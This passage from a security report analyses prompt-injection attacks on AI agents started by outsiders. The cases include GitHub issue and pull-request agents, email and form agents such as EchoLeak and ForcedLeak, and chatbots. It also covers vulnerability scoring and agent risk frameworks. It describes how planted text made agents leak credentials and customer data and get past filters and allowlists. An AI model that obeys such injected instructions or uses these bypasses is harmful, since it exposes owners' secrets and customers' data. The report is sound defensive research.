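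The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, has one entry for Cline. The entry is dated 17 February, when the unauthorised release appeared, and describes the attack on the triage agent as having "reportedly" happened. This is a sensible way to record harm, but it would leave out an agent that strangers could start for a year without incident. The missing data might look like the results of BoostSecurity's scanner, which had flagged Trivy's workflow three months before the attack. However, BoostSecurity doesn't report how many other workflows the scanner had flagged by then or how many of those attackers left alone.

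## Weaknesses researchers have shown in repositories, email, forms and chat

Security researchers have filled some of the gaps in the incident record by hijacking agents themselves, mostly in test accounts or on copies of real setups. None of the demonstrations below has a known victim.

A vendor can respond to each weakness in three ways. It can remove the trigger, so that an outsider's action no longer starts the agent. It can limit the harm, for instance by keeping a secret out of the agent's reach. Or it can leave the trigger and the potential harm as they are and try to stop the hostile text from working, with a filter or extra instructions to the model.

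### Issues and pull requests that start an agent

In December 2025, the security company Aikido published *PromptPwnd*, Daelman's account of a set of weaknesses in GitHub and GitLab workflows. It gives the most detail about Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, where new issues started an agent that sorted them. An outsider only had to file an issue to trigger the agent. The agent could comment on issues and edit them, and its run had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token with write access.

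Aikido tested the workflow on a private copy with test credentials. The agent copied its Gemini key and GitHub token into the issue's text, which anyone could have read on the public repository. The workflow included a standard precaution against script injection, but this didn't help because the model still read the issue's title.

Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. In the post, Daelman doesn't describe the change or say whether strangers could still start the agent afterwards.

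Aikido says the weaknesses affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Some of the workflows ran only for people with write access, while others ran for anyone who filed an issue. Daelman doesn't say how many were in each group, and Aikido sells a scanner for such flaws, so the figure is weak evidence of how many companies a stranger could have attacked.

The post also reports that strangers can exploit OpenAI's Codex Action only if an owner changes two settings, the list of permitted users and the limit on the agent's rights on the runner. Anthropic's Claude Code Action needs only one change. With that setting open to everyone, Aikido could almost always make Claude leak a privileged GitHub token, even when the workflow kept outside text out of the prompt and Claude fetched it with its own tools. Passing an agent only an issue's number, as Wang and colleagues recommend, therefore offers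 little protection if the agent's tools are broad.

Aonan Guan's "Comment and Control" disclosure in April 2026 covered agents from three vendors. Guan's post, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), describes two agents that start without any action by the victim. The first was Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which copied a pull request's title into its prompt and placed no limits on Claude's tools. A malicious title made Claude collect the model key and GitHub token and report them as a security finding in a comment. Both credentials also appeared in the run's log, where few maintainers would look.

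The second was Google's Gemini CLI Action, which Guan attacked with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University. The outsider wrote an issue and some comments, and the agent posted its own Gemini key in public.

GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests made from forks, so the attack on Claude works for an outsider only if the repository's owner has set the workflow to run on an event such as `pull_request_target`. GitHub now blocks that event by default. The attack on Gemini came through an issue and comments, where neither restriction applies.

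Anthropic rated its case critical, paid Guan $100, blocked the command the attack used and expanded its warnings to users. It also said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google paid $1,337 and, according to SecurityWeek, added protective instructions to the agent's prompt. These changes did not affect who could start the agents. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Claude still works in principle, though he hadn't tried to fully bypass the fix.

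Microsoft's threat intelligence team then found another way to get the model key, in Claude Code Action. When an owner lets people without write access trigger the action, it automatically removes secrets from the environment where Claude runs shell commands, but Claude's file-reading tool didn't have this protection. The researchers used a prompt injection to make Claude read the key and print it in a form that GitHub's filter for known secrets didn't detect.

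The researchers had opened the action to everyone in their lab to make sure the protection was active during the test. The result therefore applies to workflows whose owners have changed the default. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and by 5 May Anthropic had blocked the file-reading tool from opening a group of sensitive system files. A stranger admitted by the owner can still start the agent and try to inject instructions, but has one fewer way to reach the key.

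Guan argues that owners should list the tools an agent may use, because a vendor that blocks individual commands will always miss some. Microsoft's finding suggests that a short list isn't enough, because an agent that reviews code has to read files, and reading files was enough to expose the key. Keeping the key out of the agent's environment, as GitHub Agentic Workflows does, avoids the problem whichever tools the agent has.

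### Issues that someone else assigns to an agent

GitHub's Copilot coding agent, the third target in Guan's disclosure, starts when somebody assigns an issue to it, then writes code and opens a pull request. In Guan's test, the outsider wrote an issue with a harmless visible request and hidden instructions. A maintainer who saw only the visible request assigned the issue to Copilot, which put four credentials into a file and included it in its public pull request.

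GitHub had given this agent three protections beyond the model's built-in safeguards: a filter that removed secrets from the agent's commands, a scan for secrets before it submitted code, and a firewall. Guan got past all three. The firewall did little because the agent has to send its work to GitHub, and the stolen credentials left by the same route.

GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from the product's code, and GitHub then reopened the report and paid $500. GitHub called the exposure a known limitation of the current design and said it was exploring further restrictions. The agent already ran only when an insider triggered it, so a stricter check on who may assign issues would not have stopped the attack.

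GitHub did close a trigger in an earlier Copilot case. Adnan Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes an attack found in May 2025, days after the Copilot agent's release and several months before he examined Cline's agent. An outsider filed a reasonable feature request and waited for a maintainer to assign it to Copilot. In the few seconds before Copilot read the issue, the outsider replaced the text with a hostile version, which even a careful maintainer couldn't have seen when reviewing the request.

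The new text asked Copilot to add an unsafe workflow to the repository. GitHub required a maintainer to approve workflow runs that Copilot triggered, but the requirement didn't cover runs that other people triggered, so the outsider could start the new workflow with a pull request and collect the repository's secrets. A maintainer had to start the first run, but that run created a trigger that the outsider could use alone.

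Within two days of the report, GitHub stopped pull requests aimed at Copilot's branches from starting workflows through `pull_request_target`. In July it fixed the gap that let an outsider change an issue after a maintainer had assigned it. Outsiders can still write an issue and hope that a maintainer assigns it. Khan also reported a second route, which he hasn't described publicly because it still worked when he checked on 2 December 2025.

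Khan expects developers to tire of approving Copilot's runs and to automate the approval, which would leave their first look at the issue as the only human check. Levi's *GitLost* describes a case from July 2026 in which automation had removed that check too. Researchers at Noma Security attacked a workflow, built with GitHub Agentic Workflows, that started when an issue was assigned. The agent read the issue's title and body, could read other repositories in the same organisation, and could post a comment.

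The researchers filed an issue that resembled a routine request from a sales executive. When an automation assigned the issue, the agent started and posted the contents of a private repository's readme file in a public comment. GitHub's guardrails were supposed to prevent this, but the researchers tried variations until one got past them. Levi says the attack also works with other triggering events.

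A separate automation assigned each issue, so the outsider could start the agent just by filing one. Someone reading that workflow file might reasonably assume that an insider had to make the assignment. An analysis of who can trigger a workflow would have to include such automations, which may be configured elsewhere.

Levi presents GitLost as a vulnerability in GitHub's product, but the owner's choices contributed. GitHub's standard job token wouldn't have reached the private repository, so the owner must have given the agent wider read access. Without that access, the agent could have leaked little that wasn't already public. The product's limits on write actions didn't prevent the leak because it needed only a comment, and the owner had allowed comments.

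### Emails and forms that start an agent

In late October 2024, Microsoft released a video about a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how the agent watched an inbox, looked up each customer's history and emailed the right consultant. Zenity's researchers built a simplified replica with a file listing who was responsible for each account, access to customer records in Salesforce, and the ability to send email.

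Any message to the inbox started the agent, so an outsider needed only the inbox's address, which customers already had. The researchers' first emails made the agent reply with the names of its knowledge sources and a list of its tools. In the second part of *AgentFlayer*, they used those names to request data. Without any action by company staff, the agent sent back the whole account file and then dozens of customer records, as many as would fit in one email.

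These results show what the platform allowed, but McKinsey's own agent might not have leaked data, since the replica was simpler and the original may have had other safeguards.

Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid $8,000. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggest that it mainly added a classifier that blocks injection attempts before they reach the agent. The original emails stopped working, but Zenity Labs warns that other wordings will get through, because there are too many ways to phrase an instruction.

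The classifier did not limit who could trigger the agent. Zenity advises owners to specify which addresses can start an agent, which is sensible for one that serves a few colleagues or suppliers. This is harder for a customer service inbox, because the company wants to hear from people who have never written before. The company could keep the inbox open but stop the agent from emailing anyone outside the organisation. The agent could still forward requests to the right consultant, as in Microsoft's video.

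Attackers can use web forms in the same way. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports two cases from April 2026, and OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) credits both findings to Capsule Security. One involved a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents within a company. Text entered in the form could trigger an agent's connected actions and send customer data to the attacker's email address. The other involved a public form for potential customers, which accepted any text from people who hadn't logged in. Salesforce's agent treated the text as trusted instructions and could return customer data by email. Both companies have patched the flaws.

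### Text that waits for an employee's question

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Office programs, answers an employee's questions by searching the mail and files the employee can open. An outsider can't ask Copilot questions but can email the employee, and Copilot may find that email when it searches for an answer.

Aim Security used this in an attack it called EchoLeak, which it reported to Microsoft in early 2025 and disclosed on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the sequence. The outsider sends an email with instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the employee later asks Copilot about something sensitive, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. It follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer, with the sensitive information encoded in the image's web address. The employee's program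 loads the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker's server.

Press reports and the researchers called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack. Fortune (2025) wrote that a hacker could trigger it simply by sending an email. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link, but does have to use Copilot. Reddy and Gujral list this among their assumptions, along with the employee's access to something worth stealing. EchoLeak is therefore triggered indirectly, whereas any email to Zenity's Copilot Studio agent started a run, but the term "zero-click" covers both.

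Who triggers the agent affects how hard the attack is. Zenity's researchers chose when the agent ran, received its reply in seconds and used each answer to write the next email. The sender of an EchoLeak email has to wait for the user to ask a suitable question and can't be sure that Copilot will retrieve the message. The agent in Zenity's test also had a tool for sending email, so it could reply directly. Microsoft 365 Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so Aim Security had to get past filters for injected text and outside links, and a rule about where images could come from.

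Waiting for an employee to ask the agent a question helps the attacker in one way, because any check on the caller would accept the employee, who can ask without having reviewed the email. A maintainer who assigns an issue to Copilot has at least seen the issue, but an employee who asks for a project summary may not know that the outsider's email exists.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, without customers having to install anything, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against them. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft now removes some kinds of links and images from incoming outside content. It also reportedly offers options that keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. Those options come closest to blocking this kind of attack, but they also prevent Copilot from helping with some of an employee's mail.

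Other assistants that read mail have had the same problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on users who had connected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's website. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's computer and company might have no record of it. The provider fixed the flaw in August 2025.

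The Hacker News (2025) reports on ForcedLeak, a weakness that Noma Security found in July 2025 in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. The attack used Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that lets companies collect enquiries from potential customers through a form on their public websites. An outsider put instructions in the form's description field, and they stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry. The agent then followed both the instructions and the employee's request, looked up other customers' details and sent them out.

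Agentforce was supposed to contact only approved web addresses, but one of them had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. Salesforce took the address back and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for everything its agents send. The company described this as protection for when an injection succeeds. It limits the harm but leaves the form open, and Salesforce could hardly close a form meant to collect text from strangers. Customers were also advised to search their existing records for suspicious enquiries, because these could still contain planted text.

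New attacks on both products appeared after these fixes. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses that exposed customer data in September 2026. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the planted instruction again took effect only when an employee asked the AI to process the record. This time the data left through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. A list of websites an agent may contact doesn't necessarily restrict those lookups. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three more ways to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email.

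### Agents that strangers can message

By design, strangers can start a customer service chatbot and type its input. Tenable, a security company, built a test travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio and showed in December 2025 that a customer could get the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 a night to $0 by chatting with it. The attack needed no technical skill or hidden text.

Restricting who can start this agent would defeat its purpose. Its owner can instead restrict what it does, for example by letting it read prices but not change them, or by having ordinary software check that a customer may edit a given field. Microsoft describes a Copilot Studio agent's abilities as effectively equivalent to running code in the company's environment, and promotes real-time protection in its Defender security software to reduce the risk. This protection also acts after the stranger has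 started the agent. The Telegram assistant that JAW hijacked on n8n had the same open trigger and far more dangerous tools.

A personal agent normally serves only one person. OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, can take requests through chat apps. The owner can limit it to approved senders or let anyone message it. If only the owner is approved, a stranger's message doesn't start a run, but the agent may later read a web page or email that a stranger wrote. If anyone can message it, a stranger can start an agent that may have access to the owner's files and accounts.

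Security companies have scanned the internet for exposed OpenClaw installations, but their counts could be higher or lower than the number of agents that strangers can start. A scan finds installations that answer when contacted over the internet, and some of these might require a password or be unused. It misses any agent on a home computer that accepts no connections from the internet but obeys anyone who messages it through a chat app.

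### What carries over between platforms

The table compares the fixes in cases where researchers or vendors have described them.

| Case | Who starts the run | What the vendor changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Outsider | Blocked one command | Limits harm |
| Gemini CLI Action | Outsider | Added instructions to the prompt | May make the model more resistant |
| Claude Code Action | Outsider, if the owner allows it | Blocked access to sensitive files | Limits harm |
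| GitHub Copilot (Khan's attack) | Maintainer, then outsider | Blocked the outsider's follow-up run and late changes to the issue | Closes a trigger and a path for text |
| Copilot Studio inbox | Outsider | Apparently added an injection classifier | Filters text |
| EchoLeak | Employee | Removed some outside links and images, and reportedly let customers exclude outside content | Limits harm and can close the path |
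| ForcedLeak | Employee | Enforced a list of trusted addresses | Limits harm |

Only GitHub's response to Khan closed a trigger, an accidental one that no owner wanted. In most of the other cases, the open trigger or the outside text was part of the product's purpose, so the vendor could hardly remove it for everyone. Owners have more freedom to remove it, because they know whether their agent needs input from strangers.

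Data also escapes in similar ways across platforms. GitHub's firewall, Microsoft's rule about images and Salesforce's list of addresses all allowed certain destinations, and in each case the researchers got the data out through one of them. For EchoLeak, the approved destination was a Microsoft Teams service that passed requests on to other sites. Restricting where an agent can send data is still worthwhile because it forced the researchers to find such a gap, but the restriction fails if an attacker can use any destination on the list to get data out.

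Identity checks work less well for email and forms than for repositories. A GitHub workflow can refuse anyone without write access. An agent reading email can see the sender's address but can't tell from it whether the sender should have any authority, and an agent reading a public form may have no information about who submitted it. Owners of these agents therefore have to rely more on limiting the tools and data the agent can use.

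Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for every customer at once because it runs the service, but a corrected workflow template on GitHub doesn't reach projects that have already copied it. Researchers can inspect public workflows on GitHub, but they can't see how a company has configured its Copilot Studio or Agentforce agents. They have shown that such agents can be vulnerable, but they have no comparable way to count how many are, and the rates measured on GitHub can't be used as an estimate.

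## How vulnerability scores count who can attack

A company that receives several reports of this kind has to decide which flaws to fix first, and often uses a severity score to do so. The most widely used is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident teams, owns and maintains it. CVSS scores have always depended partly on how much access an attacker needs, but the criteria were written for ordinary software, and scorers apply them inconsistently to agents.

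### The version 3.1 formula

A score starts with the Base metrics, which describe the flaw itself rather than any one installation of the software. Four of them make up the exploitability part of the score. The table gives their meanings and weights in version 3.1, which many advisories still use.

| Metric | What it records | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
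| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What authority the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction | Whether anyone else has to take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |

The formula multiplies the four weights:

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

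The other part of the score, impact, depends on the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each counts 0.56 if the harm is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)]

The Base score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. CVSS calls it a change of scope when a flaw lets an attacker harm something beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary. In that case, the impact formula changes and the weights for Low and High privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5.

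The next table shows two scores for the same flaw, with only Privileges Required changed between them. An attacker can exploit the flaw over the network, with low complexity and no help from anyone else. It has a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and its scope is unchanged.

| | Privileges Required: None | Privileges Required: Low |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84 |
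| Impact | 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87 | 5.87 |
| Sum | 9.76 | 8.71 |
| Base score | 9.8 (Critical) | 8.8 (High) |

If the attacker needed administrative control, the score would be 7.2. If the attack instead needed another person's help, the score would be 8.8, the same as if it needed an ordinary account, because both requirements have a weight of 0.62.

Access affects a CVSS score much less than it affects Manadhata and Wing's metric, where requiring a login cut a function's contribution to a third. In CVSS, access changes only exploitability, which supplies at most about 4 of the 10 points. The weights reflect the judgement of FIRST's working group rather than estimates of how often attackers succeed. The group sorted real vulnerabilities by severity, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its results roughly matched the group's judgements.

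### What the Base score leaves to the owner

Attack Vector is the metric most clearly meant to reflect the number of possible attackers. FIRST gives Network the highest weight because more people can attack over a network than with physical access to a machine. But an agent on GitHub is reachable over the network whether its owner lets everyone start it or only three maintainers, so Attack Vector has the same value in both cases. Any difference in the score has to come from Privileges Required and User Interaction.

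The Base score also does not depend on how an owner has set up the software. If an attack works only in a certain configuration, FIRST tells scorers to assume that configuration. Suppose strangers can exploit a flaw in Claude Code Action only if the owner lets people without write access trigger it. Scorers would rate the flaw as if every owner allowed this, although most keep the default.

Owners can correct for this with Environmental metrics, which replace Base values with ones that fit their own installation. In FIRST's example, a function needs high privileges by default but none in one organisation's setup, so the analyst changes Privileges Required from High to None. This closely resembles opening an agent to strangers. For the full-impact flaw above, the change would raise the score from 7.2 to 9.8. Environmental metrics are the place in CVSS where an owner could record trigger exposure,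 but each owner has to do it, and usually only the Base metrics are public.

### Changes in version 4.0

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaced the multiplication with a lookup based on experts' ranking of combinations. It also split User Interaction into three values, including Passive and Active. Passive covers limited, involuntary involvement, such as viewing a web page that someone has tampered with. Active covers specific, conscious steps, such as importing a file or dismissing a warning. Version 4.0 also retired scope and rated the harm to other systems separately.

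A new metric, Attack Requirements, records whether success depends on conditions in the target's deployment that the attacker doesn't fully control. FIRST's main example is a race condition, where the attacker may have to try several times. Prompt injection often needs several tries too, but a scorer can only mark the condition as present or absent, so an injection that works half the time gets the same value as one that works once in a thousand attempts. The new definition of Attack Complexity excludes the number of attempts.

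Version 4.0 also adds that an account people can create for themselves generally doesn't count as a privilege if the attacker can obtain it as part of the attack. The definition in version 3.1 doesn't include this.

### Whether a free GitHub account is a privilege

By that rule, a free GitHub account is not a privilege, since anyone can create one in minutes. Under version 3.1, the stronger argument is for None, because the metric concerns authority over the vulnerable component and a new account has no authority over somebody else's repository. A scorer could still argue for Low, because the attacker has to log in as an ordinary GitHub user.

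CVE-2026-44246 reflects the second view. It covers an issue-triage workflow in nnU-Net, software for dividing images into labelled regions, and is one of the two CVEs that came from TaintAWI's reports. According to the official record, MITRE's *nnU-Net* (2026), any logged-in GitHub user could open an issue and reach a Claude agent that could run commands. The owners' list of permitted users contained whoever had just opened the issue. This has the same effect as a wildcard that admits everyone, but a scanner that looks only for wildcards might miss it.

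The record includes a vector, the standard shorthand for a set of CVSS answers. It lists Attack Vector as Network, Attack Complexity as Low, and both Privileges Required and User Interaction as None. Scope is Changed, with low harm to confidentiality and integrity and none to availability. The score is 7.2, or High. If the scorer had counted the GitHub account as a Low privilege, the score would be 6.4, or Medium.

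The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2026-44246 Detail*, had no version 4.0 assessment to compare with this when NVD last modified it on 19 May 2026. NVD classified the flaw as a general injection weakness, while GitHub, which issued the CVE, classified it as prompt injection.

The other vulnerability, CVE-2026-42848, is in a workflow in xtuner, a tool for adapting language models. Wang and colleagues report that text from a comment reached Claude Code Action, but they give no vector. If any commenter could start the workflow, the two access metrics should match nnU-Net's.

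A flaw in Claude Code Action itself was scored the opposite way. GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code Action* (2026) explains that the action loaded a file of tool settings from the pull request it was reviewing. An outsider could use that file to run code on the runner and expose secrets, without having to persuade the model of anything. Anyone can open a pull request on a public repository, yet the vector lists Privileges Required as Low. That is hard to reconcile with version 4.0's sentence about self-service accounts, unless the scorer was thinking of private repositories. The score was 5.3, or Medium. OSV (2026), a database of open-source vulnerabilities, adds that the fix takes the settings from the project's own branch instead.

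In April 2026, Google's Gemini CLI had a flaw that let outsiders run code, mainly in automated settings such as GitHub Actions. Penligent's *Gemini CLI RCE, Workspace Trust and the CI/CD Agent Attack Surface* reports that GitHub's advisory scored it 10.0 under CVSS 3.1. A 10.0 requires both Privileges Required and User Interaction to be None, so the scorer must have decided that an attacker needed neither privileges nor a user's help. That decision can't explain the whole gap between 10.0 and 5.3, because the two advisories use different versions of CVSS and may assume different harm.

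Scorers also disagree about privileges when no agent trigger is involved. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) compares NVD's ratings with those of HiddenLayer, an AI security company. For CVE-2024-24590, the two matched on seven of eight metrics, but HiddenLayer rated Privileges Required as Low and NVD's analyst rated it as None. Under the CVSS formula, that difference raises the score from 8.0 to 8.8.

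### Whether an insider's request is user interaction

FIRST defines User Interaction by whether an attacker can exploit a flaw at will or needs a separate user to take part. This distinction is very close to the one between direct and indirect triggering. A maintainer who asks an agent to read a stranger's issue is a separate user taking part, so the CVSS 3.1 definition suggests a value of Required.

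In version 4.0, the scorer must choose between Passive and Active. An employee who asks Copilot for a project summary, unaware that a hostile email exists, fits Passive well. A maintainer who assigns a particular issue to an agent is harder to classify. Assigning the issue is a deliberate act involving the attacker's text, which suggests Active, but the maintainer may have seen only the harmless part of that text and may not have dismissed any warning.

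The Claude Code Action advisory sets User Interaction to None. It states that the attack needed a privileged user or an automatic trigger to start the action. FIRST tells scorers to assume the configuration an attack needs, so they can assume the automatic trigger, which makes None correct. The same Base score therefore covers repositories where a stranger could start the run and repositories where the stranger had to wait for a maintainer to start it.

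Two flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show that scoring practice is unsettled. In both, the list of approved actions was too broad, so outside text in a developer's session could cause data to be sent out without the usual confirmation. GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) describes a flaw involving commands, and Cybersecurity Help's *Permissive List of Allowed Inputs in Claude Code* (2026) describes one involving a website. The two flaws' score vectors match on Attack Vector, Attack Complexity and every kind of impact, but differ on all three remaining access metrics.

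| Flaw | CVSS version | Attack Requirements | Privileges Required | User Interaction | Score or label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net triage workflow | 3.1 | Not in this version | None | None | 7.2 (High) |
| Claude Code Action, tool settings | 4.0 | Present | Low | None | 5.3 (Medium) |
| Claude Code, approved commands | 4.0 | None | None | Passive | 7.1 (High) |
| Claude Code, approved website | 4.0 | Present | Low | None | Low or Medium |

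For the flaw with approved commands, the scorer assumed that the developer had to take part and that the attacker needed no privileges. For the flaw with the approved website, the scorer assumed that the attacker needed privileges but no user had to take part. Nothing in the descriptions explains why planting text in a developer's session should need an account only in the second case. The scorers seem to have agreed that the attack was not fully open but recorded the obstacle under different headings.

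The website flaw's label also depends on the database. Cybersecurity Help labels it Low, while *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, labels it Medium. Cybersecurity Help's vector has an extra term indicating that nobody had reported an exploit, which may explain the lower label.

### Cline's advisories

The advisory for Cline's unauthorised release has no vector to compare. GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the incident Low, explaining that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that nothing else in the package had changed. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting cline package, versions =2.3.0* (2026) rates the same release critical and classes it as malicious. GitHub's rating appears to be based on what the attacker chose to install, while Snyk's appears to be based on what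 an attacker with control of the package could have installed.

Both entries start from the stolen publishing token, and neither scores the triage workflow that Khan reported. Someone who relied on the advisories would learn which package version to remove, but not that for seven weeks strangers had been able to start an agent.

Other Cline flaws do have scores. GitHub Advisory Database's *Cline Kanban Server has a Cross-Origin WebSocket Hijacking Vulnerability* (2026) describes a small server that Cline's command-line tool runs on the developer's computer. The server didn't check where connections came from, so any website the developer visited could connect to it. The flaw scores 9.6. Its vector lists Privileges Required as None, and User Interaction as Required because the developer has to visit the site. INCIBE gives 8.8 to a similar flaw in another Cline component that let a hostile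 website change settings and run commands.

The server scored well above nnU-Net's workflow, even though an attacker had to wait for a developer to visit a website before attacking the server but could start nnU-Net's agent at any time. The server scored higher because its impact was rated high in all three respects. That order is reasonable for ranking severity, but owners can't use a list sorted by CVSS score to find the agents that strangers can start most easily.

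### SSVC

The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, developed it as a set of decision trees for different users. An organisation that runs the affected software answers four questions: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much harm a successful attack would do to people and to the organisation's work. The answers lead to one of four outcomes, from deferring the fix to making it immediately.

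System exposure has three values. It is small for a local program or a tightly controlled network, controlled for a networked service with some access restrictions, and open for an internet service whose owner can't realistically restrict access. A labeller that responds to every new issue would be open, and one that only collaborators can start would probably be controlled. Unlike a CVSS Base score, the value describes a particular installation, so two owners of the same software can reach different decisions.

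The question about automation is whether an attacker could reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them. It comes closer than any CVSS Base metric to counting repeated attempts, which mattered so much in the prt-scan campaign. CVSS 4.0 has a similar metric, Automatable, but it is one of the supplemental metrics, which don't change the score (FIRST, 2023).

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added three SSVC answers to nnU-Net's record the day after publication. It noted that a demonstration of the attack existed, that an attacker could automate it, and that the attacker would gain only partial control. CISA's answers don't include system exposure, which normally depends on where each organisation runs the software. But nnU-Net's workflow ran in the project's own public repository, so anyone reading the record could have answered "open" for exposure.

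People who design their own SSVC tree can also include CERT/CC's *Privileges Required*, which is CVSS's question about privileges with the same three answers. They would then face the same uncertainty about free accounts.

### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has been drafting an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) because CVSS was designed for software that behaves predictably. Its 2025 draft combines a flaw's CVSS Base score with a second score for agentic traits, such as autonomy, use of tools and unpredictable behaviour. These traits can make a successful attack more harmful, but they describe the agent, not who can start it. A labeller open to everyone and an identical one open only to maintainers would be equally autonomous and have the same tools.

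The draft inherits Privileges Required and User Interaction from CVSS, along with the disagreements over how to apply them. It averages the two scores before adjusting for the level of threat, so the one-point difference between None and Low in the worked example shrinks to half a point.

### Open triggers without a score

CVSS, SSVC and AIVSS all start from a flaw that someone has already identified. An open trigger is often an intended feature, as it is for OpenAI's labeller or a customer service inbox. Someone has to decide that the trigger, the prompt and the permissions together amount to a vulnerability before there is anything to score.

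The catalogues are also designed for products with versions. nnU-Net's record lists every version before 2.4.1 as affected, but the vulnerable file was a workflow in the project's repository. A hospital using an older version to analyse scans wasn't exposed through that workflow, and updating its copy would not have protected the repository. Someone who had copied the workflow into another project could be exposed whichever version of nnU-Net they used.

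Many maintainers fix such workflows without a CVE. Of the 21 fixes that Wang and colleagues list, two have CVE numbers, six have one pending and 13 show neither. The list also gives no number for OpenAI's labeller or Google's example workflow. Some of the 13 are in projects with only a few stars, where a public record would help very few people, but one is in dyad, an app builder with more than 20,000 stars.

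Large vendors have done the same with flaws in their own products. Guan's "Comment and Control" disclosure described attacks on products from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Anthropic rated the attack on its security reviewer 9.4 out of 10, but none of the three vendors issued a CVE or a public advisory. A company that checks its software against CVE records would have found no warning there.

A vendor's published score may not cover an owner's risky setting. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports that Anthropic scored one group of flaws in the action at 7.8 and said attackers had exploited some variants before disclosure. The article treats misconfiguration of the setting that admits people without write access as a separate finding. An update can repair the flaws, but owners have to find and change the setting themselves.

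## How agent risk frameworks treat outside triggers

CVSS and SSVC apply once somebody has found a flaw. Security researchers, companies and governments have also published frameworks for judging an agent as a whole, which an owner can use before anyone reports a problem. These frameworks regularly cover whether an agent reads content from people its owner doesn't trust, but they less often cover who can trigger the agent, and usually do so under another heading.

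### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises people who assemble their own agents to avoid the combination.

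Untrusted content here means any text or images from an attacker that could reach the model. One of Willison's examples is an email tool, since anyone can write to an inbox. Another is a GitHub connector that could read public issues, read private repositories and open pull requests, so a single tool supplied all three abilities. A hostile email counts as untrusted content whether it starts the agent or waits in the inbox until the owner asks for a summary.

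The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, extends the idea to other harmful actions. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** the agent can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change something or communicate externally.

Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision from a person or some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

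Meta's main example is an assistant that reads and answers email. Its developer could let it process only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. Running it in a test environment without real data removes B. Requiring a person to approve each draft, or allowing only trusted recipients, restricts C. An agent can also change from one pair to another. For example, it might browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose its outside connection before gaining that access.

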